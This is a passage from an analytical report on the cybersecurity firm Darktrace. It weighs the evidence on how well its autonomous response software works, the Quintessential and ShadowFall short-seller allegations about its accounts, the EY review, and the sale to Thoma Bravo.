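These ratings may be unreliable. Reviewers choose to write, and a company that tried the software and dropped it may not bother. At least nine of the G2 reviews date from July 2018, which suggests that someone was asking for them. One four-and-a-half-star review praises the "work culture" and "fun atmosphere", so its author probably worked for a security company and was not a customer. Another is about advertising and doesn't describe the product. On PeerSpot, one enthusiastic reviewer works for an IT consultancy and says his customers look pleased after deployment.

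Review sites are also inconsistent about false positives. PeerSpot's overview credits Darktrace with "minimal false positives", then lists fewer false positives among the improvements users want. Critics can be as partial as supporters, especially rival vendors such as Vectra and ExtraHop.

### What outsiders can check

An outsider judging autonomous response would want to know how often it blocks legitimate work, how many real attacks it misses, and how many customers let it act alone. Darktrace's case studies and the customer reviews include none of these figures. Even if many customers switch to autonomous mode within weeks, some may later restrict it again.

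One customer, a network security officer reviewing the product on G2, credits it with cutting containment times from hours to minutes but says its decisions can be opaque. That makes it difficult to explain to executives or compliance teams why the software took an action.

A customer can estimate how often the product would block legitimate activity by running it in human confirmation mode for a few months. Missed attacks are harder to count, because nobody knows about them unless they cause damage or the customer staged them as a test.

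Designing a fair test is also difficult. Axelsson discussed an evaluation for DARPA, the American military research agency, that used simulated traffic to test signature-based detectors. Detection rates fell sharply when the testers introduced unfamiliar attacks, but false alarms did not rise. He suspected that false alarms stayed level because the harmless traffic had not changed. A good test of Darktrace would need both new attacks and new harmless behaviour, such as a department adopting a cloud service for the first time.

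The Stack advised buyers of endpoint security to look at tests by MITRE Engenuity, which imitate the methods of known criminal groups and check whether products identify them. Such tests are valuable, but a product that flagged everything would get a perfect score on a test that counted only detections.

The research firm Gartner named Darktrace a Leader in its 2025 Magic Quadrant for network detection and response, tools that look for attackers in network traffic, according to the product description on G2. Gartner's quadrants rate vendors on "completeness of vision" and "ability to execute". Darktrace says Gartner placed it one category lower on vision in email security, as a Challenger.

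A Leader rating from Gartner is decent evidence that Darktrace is a serious competitor, and it counts against the view that the company has little substance beyond its marketing. But Gartner also considers factors such as sales and financial health, so a vendor could score well without anyone having counted how often its product wrongly blocks legitimate activity.

### Approval in other products

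Microsoft made Perception, a system of AI agents for finding and fixing security problems, generally available in November 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*). Microsoft agrees with Darktrace that attackers now move "at machine speed", but Perception asks for human approval before taking high-impact actions.

A small survey suggests that many security teams are similarly cautious. Tines, which sells automation software, surveyed 70 security leaders and practitioners and reported the results in *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn’t* (2026), a sponsored article it wrote for Cybersecurity Dive. Of those surveyed, 64 per cent used AI to detect threats and only 26 per cent used it for containment, such as isolating a computer or disabling an account. Distrust may not explain the whole gap, since respondents also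 cited compliance requirements and a lack of resources.

Tines gives the example of an account that supports payment processing. Even if an AI agent correctly suspects that an attacker has taken over the account, the business may not want the agent to disable it and interrupt payments. Tines recommends that security teams and service owners agree in advance on when the software may act alone, including what happens if the person who should approve an action is unavailable. In its survey, 91 per cent of respondents planned to give AI more autonomy in 2027.

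## The short sellers, the EY review and the sale to Thoma Bravo

Darktrace publishes little about how often its software is right, so the number and satisfaction of its customers have often served as evidence of its quality instead, as in the company's reply to Peel Hunt. Short sellers, who profit if a company's share price falls, challenged that evidence. If some sales were fictitious, or if customers bought after a hard sell and soon left, Darktrace's growth would be a poor guide to the quality of its software.

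### The links to Autonomy

Much of the suspicion stemmed from the sale of Mike Lynch's previous company, Autonomy. Hewlett-Packard (HP) bought it in 2011 for $11.1 billion and wrote down its value by $8.8 billion within a year, according to Insurance Journal (2026). HP accused Lynch and Autonomy's finance chief, Sushovan Hussain, of inflating the company's value before the sale.

Several of Autonomy's senior people then moved to Darktrace. *Autonomy 2.0?* (2023), a report by the short seller Quintessential Capital Management, traces their careers. Hussain was a Darktrace director until 2016. Poppy Gustafsson, Darktrace's chief executive at the time of the report, had been a corporate controller at Autonomy, and Nicole Eagan, Darktrace's strategy chief, had run Autonomy's marketing. Stephen Chamberlain, Autonomy's former vice-president for finance, was Darktrace's operations chief until 2020.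 Lynch and his wife still owned about 12 per cent of Darktrace in early 2023.

In 2022 the High Court in London found Lynch and Hussain liable to HP. The judge also placed Eagan, who was not a defendant, in the "clique" responsible for overstating Autonomy's value (Cunha, 2022). Hussain served a prison sentence in the United States for fraud.

In the American criminal case, a San Francisco jury acquitted Lynch in June 2024 of one count of conspiracy and 14 of wire fraud, according to Reuters' *British tech pioneer Mike Lynch acquitted at US fraud trial* (2024). It also acquitted Chamberlain. Both men died that August, Lynch when his yacht sank off Sicily and Chamberlain after a car hit him. Lynch's acquittal does not contradict the civil judgment, because a criminal conviction requires much stronger proof.

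The civil case is still going. By March 2026 Lynch's estate owed HP £920 million, including interest and costs. Colliander (2026) reports in *Slaget om 920 miljoner pund* that in late August the Court of Appeal let the estate challenge the ruling on four of its 14 proposed grounds. One issue is whether Lynch knew about Autonomy's false accounting.

Quintessential published its report before the acquittal, so its account of Autonomy is now out of date. The firm conceded that shared staff do not prove shared wrongdoing. The staff connection was a good reason to examine Darktrace's accounts closely, but it is not evidence of what they contained.

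### Two short sellers

ShadowFall, a hedge fund led by Matthew Earl, bet against Darktrace in October 2021, the same month as Peel Hunt's note. The bet became public the following January, when the Telegraph obtained a note to ShadowFall's clients. The note described the quality of the business as "watery-thin" and blamed an "aggressive, promotional, sales focus", according to Sharecast News' *Darktrace under attack from short seller ShadowFall* (2022). ShadowFall would not disclose the size of its bet.

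ShadowFall later estimated that Darktrace's sales commissions were about 20 per cent of sales in 2021. Employees' reviews on the jobs site Glassdoor suggested that sales staff received closer to 5 per cent. Quintessential found the gap disturbing, but anonymous reviews are weak evidence of a company's total commission bill.

Quintessential, a New York hedge fund, disclosed its own short position on 30 January 2023, and Darktrace's shares fell 13 per cent that day. The fund's report has the same date but came out the next day. The shares then fell to a record low of 198p (Bloomberg Tax, *Darktrace Shares Reach Record Low After Short Seller Report*, 2023) before recovering to about 210p. Quintessential told Reuters that its position was 1.3 per cent of Darktrace's shares (BusinessLIVE, 2023), which would have been worth about £20 million. Darktrace put it at 0.86 per cent.

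As a short seller, Quintessential stood to gain from the alarm it caused, and it argued that the shares could lose another 85 per cent. But short sellers also need to be right fairly often for people to listen to their next report, and Quintessential says its earlier work exposed frauds at Globo and Folli Follie.

Quintessential's researchers read company filings and the Autonomy court papers, interviewed people in the industry and visited offices. They concentrated on Italy, Monaco, Malta, Switzerland and parts of Latin America, especially Central America, while Darktrace claimed customers in over 100 countries. Nearly all the transactions they described predated the flotation in April 2021. They deliberately picked the worst cases, so the sample cannot show how common such deals were. Quintessential admitted that this was hard to estimate, though it feared the problem was widespread.

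### The alleged sales methods

Darktrace made roughly a third of its sales through resellers and other partners. Quintessential alleged that some of these sales worked as follows:

1. Darktrace, short of revenue for the period, asks a reseller to sign a contract on behalf of a prospective customer who is still trying out the product.
2. Darktrace records a sale. The reseller assumes that it will owe nothing until the customer buys.
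3. If the customer does buy, the reseller pays Darktrace. The sale is real, but Darktrace has recorded it too early.
4. If the customer drops out, the reseller is left with a debt. Darktrace sponsors a marketing event run by the reseller, which uses the money to pay for the software.

In the last case, Darktrace would in effect be buying its own product. Quintessential thought an auditor could miss this, because there would be a signed contract with the reseller and a Darktrace appliance on the supposed customer's premises.

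The best-supported example concerns Bolton Group, a consumer goods company. Quintessential alleged that a small Italian reseller signed a €1 million contract on Bolton's behalf in June 2018. Bolton's technology director supported part of this account, confirming to the researchers that the group had negotiated with Darktrace but decided not to buy. Quintessential did not know whether Darktrace had kept the sale in its accounts.

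The evidence that money went back to resellers is weaker. In one case, a reseller held three sponsored events in Italian cities a few months after Verona's airport allegedly backed out of a purchase. The timing is suggestive, but software companies routinely sponsor partners' events.

Quintessential also alleged that Darktrace sold some appliances while recording them as loans. A company must count the cost of equipment it sells immediately, but can spread the cost of equipment it lends over several years. Under Darktrace's five-year schedule, only $2,000 of the cost of a $10,000 appliance would appear in the first year's accounts, making that year's profit look higher. Recording the sale as a loan would also make one-off hardware revenue look like recurring software income, which investors value more.

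Quintessential cited contracts with American local authorities, including the cities of Elgin and Tukwila, as evidence of appliance sales. The contracts alone do not show how Darktrace recorded them.

### Darktrace's reply

Darktrace first said that the short seller behind the report had never contacted it. In a fuller answer on 1 February, Darktrace (2023) said that a reseller's contract with Darktrace had to match the reseller's contract with the customer, and that Darktrace insisted on seeing the signed customer contract. It also said that, while preparing for the flotation, it had found "a small number of contracts" that it could not validate, and had left them out of all its accounts as a public company, including figures going back to 2018.

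This careful answer does not rule out that some early deals happened much as Quintessential described. But if Darktrace really excluded them, they did not mislead investors in the flotation.

Darktrace said that marketing events with partners had consistently cost well under 0.5 per cent of revenue. Its *Final Results* (2021) reported revenue of $281.3 million in the year to June 2021, up from $199.1 million the year before. If Darktrace's figure is right, the events cost less than $1.4 million in a year when revenue grew by $82 million, so sponsorship of them could have paid for very few fictitious sales. The figure does not rule out sales being recorded early, because that requires no sponsorship.

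Darktrace agreed that it sometimes sold appliances, usually to government bodies or regulated firms that had to own their equipment, and said it recorded the full cost at once. That is consistent with the contracts with local authorities. It also said subscriptions brought in over 99.5 per cent of revenue, but this is less persuasive because the allegation was that Darktrace had misclassified some sales.

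Quintessential had also noticed that payments received more than a year in advance had fallen from 33 per cent of sales in 2018 to 9 per cent in 2022. It suspected Darktrace of counting some of this money as revenue too soon. Darktrace gave an ordinary explanation, saying that most customers paid annually and that a few unusually large advance payments were running down.

### Whether customers stayed

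Churn, the share of business a company loses as customers leave, bears more directly on the product. Darktrace reported annual churn of 7.7 per cent. Quintessential called this misleading because Darktrace's contracts lasted about three years on average, so most customers could not leave in any given year. It said some analysts put the true rate as high as 30 per cent.

Suppose a new firm signs up 100 customers in its first year, 200 in its second and 400 in its third, all on three-year contracts. It starts its fourth year with 700 customers, but only the first 100 contracts expire that year. If 30 of those 100 customers leave, the firm can report churn of 30 out of 700, or about 4 per cent. Quintessential would divide the 30 by the 100 customers the firm had three years earlier, and get 30 per cent.

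The criticism is sound, but the two percentages measure different things. The 30 per cent is the share of customers who leave when their three-year contracts expire. If the firm had a steady 300 customers, with 100 contracts expiring each year, it would lose the same 30 customers and report annual churn of 10 per cent. Growth hides more than half of the annual rate in this example, but the true annual rate is still far below 30 per cent.

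Darktrace was also growing more slowly than the firm in the example. At its 2021 revenue growth rate of 41 per cent, Quintessential's method would raise 7.7 per cent to about 15 per cent, so the highest estimates must also rest on something else.

Later results allow a better test, because slower growth hides less churn. Darktrace's customer base grew by 45 per cent in the year to June 2021 but by only 10.6 per cent in the year to June 2024. Quintessential had predicted that disappointed customers would let their contracts lapse, and most contracts signed before the flotation had probably come up for renewal by June 2024. Reported churn should have risen if many customers were leaving, but it fell by half a percentage point to 6.3 per cent, according to the investor service Quartr. This figure measures revenue, so it could conceal the loss of many small customers, but the predicted collapse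 did not happen.

### Complaints about the product

Quintessential listed five recurring criticisms of the software:

- It missed attacks, both real ones and tests.
- It produced many false positives even after the learning period.
- Its elaborate interface was "smoke & mirrors".
- It could not detect a threat that was already present when the customer installed it.
- It cost too much compared with the alternatives.

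Quintessential based these claims on interviews, in which most people were sceptical of the product and a few thought well of it. It did not say how many people it had interviewed, and it added negative posts that it had selected from Reddit. It gave no test results. The complaints about false positives and price are more credible because they match what customers say on review sites.

The fourth complaint is about a real problem for any system that learns what is normal. If malware on a device is already contacting its controller every hour when the learning starts, the system may learn those calls as part of the device's pattern of life. Comparing the device with similar ones should help, unless the malware has infected them too.

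Quintessential also conceded that Darktrace had "a real product with legitimate sales", unlike some frauds it had investigated. It was therefore accusing Darktrace of exaggerating a genuine business.

### The EY review

On 20 February 2023 Darktrace hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) to review its financial processes and controls. EY reported to the chair of the audit committee, according to Darktrace's *Appointment of Ernst & Young LLP* (2023). The review covered most of the disputed areas: contracts with resellers, marketing spending, customers' rights to cancel, appliances and advance payments. Darktrace later added the calculation of recurring revenue and the status of certain outside relationships to the review.

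The review ended that July. Darktrace's *Conclusion of Ernst & Young LLP Review* (2023) said that EY had unrestricted access to staff, partners and customers. EY found controls that needed improvement, and "a small number of errors and inconsistencies" in a sample of new reseller contracts weighted towards the riskier ones. Darktrace's management and board judged these immaterial to the accounts, a judgement the company did not attribute to EY.

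Darktrace withheld the full report as commercially sensitive but gave copies to two regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Financial Reporting Council (FRC). The FRC had separately inspected Grant Thornton's audit of Darktrace's 2022 accounts and reported no key findings. The inspection is useful independent evidence, but most of the disputed deals took place before the year it covered.

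*Darktrace shares surge after probe into finances closes* (Wise, 2023) reported that Gabriel Grego, Quintessential's founder, said the announcement "does little to mollify our concerns" and asked Darktrace to publish the details. He was right that investors needed the report to judge how far EY had looked into the old transactions. But his claim that the errors confirmed his allegations is a stretch. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said they would have been surprised if such a review had found no errors.

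The shares rose as much as 26 per cent that day. UKTN's *Darktrace shares surge as review finds no evidence of fraud* (2023) went further than the company's announcement, which did not mention fraud. EY's review makes large, continuing misstatements much less likely, but does not establish what happened in a few Italian deals in 2018.

### The sale and the slowdown

Thoma Bravo, which specialises in software companies, had first considered buying Darktrace in 2022. The talks ended that September and the shares fell by more than a quarter, according to FXStreet (2022). Quintessential called the failure "mysterious" and treated it as a warning sign.

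That inference looks weaker now, because Thoma Bravo came back and bought Darktrace. The two boards agreed the deal on 26 April 2024 and completed it on 1 October, as Darktrace's *Scheme of Arrangement becomes Effective* (2024) records. The price of $5.3 billion, or about £4.3 billion, was nearly three times Darktrace's market value just after Quintessential's report.

Thoma Bravo knew about the allegations and had strong reason to check them before paying. But a high price does not guarantee sound accounts. HP paid more than twice as much for Autonomy and regretted it within a year.

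Growth has been the bigger problem since then. Revenue rose by about 31 per cent in the year to June 2023 and 26 per cent the year after. Darktrace had 9,735 customers in June 2024 and put the number at "nearly 10,000" in August 2026. That implies an increase of less than 3 per cent in two years, although existing customers may be spending more.

The company has also changed chief executive repeatedly. Gustafsson stepped down in September 2024, shortly before the sale closed, and Jill Popelka, the chief operating officer, replaced her. Popelka left in January 2026 after 16 months. Charles Goodman, the chairman, took over temporarily and said the company had to focus on "re-accelerating" growth (Quested, 2026, *US owner seeks new CEO for AI cyber security company Darktrace*). According to BusinessCloud, the board reportedly forced Popelka out because revenue was not growing fast enough. BusinessCloud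 also credits her with moving the sales records from spreadsheets to a customer database. Ed Jennings, who had run the software company Quickbase, took over on 23 March.

### Sound accounts and sound software

EY checked Darktrace's contracts and controls. It did not test whether Antigena blocked the right connections, and Darktrace had not asked it to. Even if every allegation about resellers were true, false sales to companies that never used the software would not change how it handled ransomware for its actual users. A company with perfect accounts can also sell a product that misses attacks.

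The purchase price is a little more informative, since the buyer of a software company cares whether customers will renew. But Thoma Bravo was paying for future profits, which also depend on the sales force, the brand and the difficulty of switching to a rival. Thoma Bravo may have examined the software's error rates before buying, but the price does not reveal them.

Of the figures in Darktrace's financial results, renewals are the best evidence about the product. A customer who renews after three years has seen how often the software interrupts legitimate work and evidently finds that tolerable. But renewals, like customer surveys, provide little evidence about missed attacks, and some customers may have kept the software in human confirmation mode the whole time.
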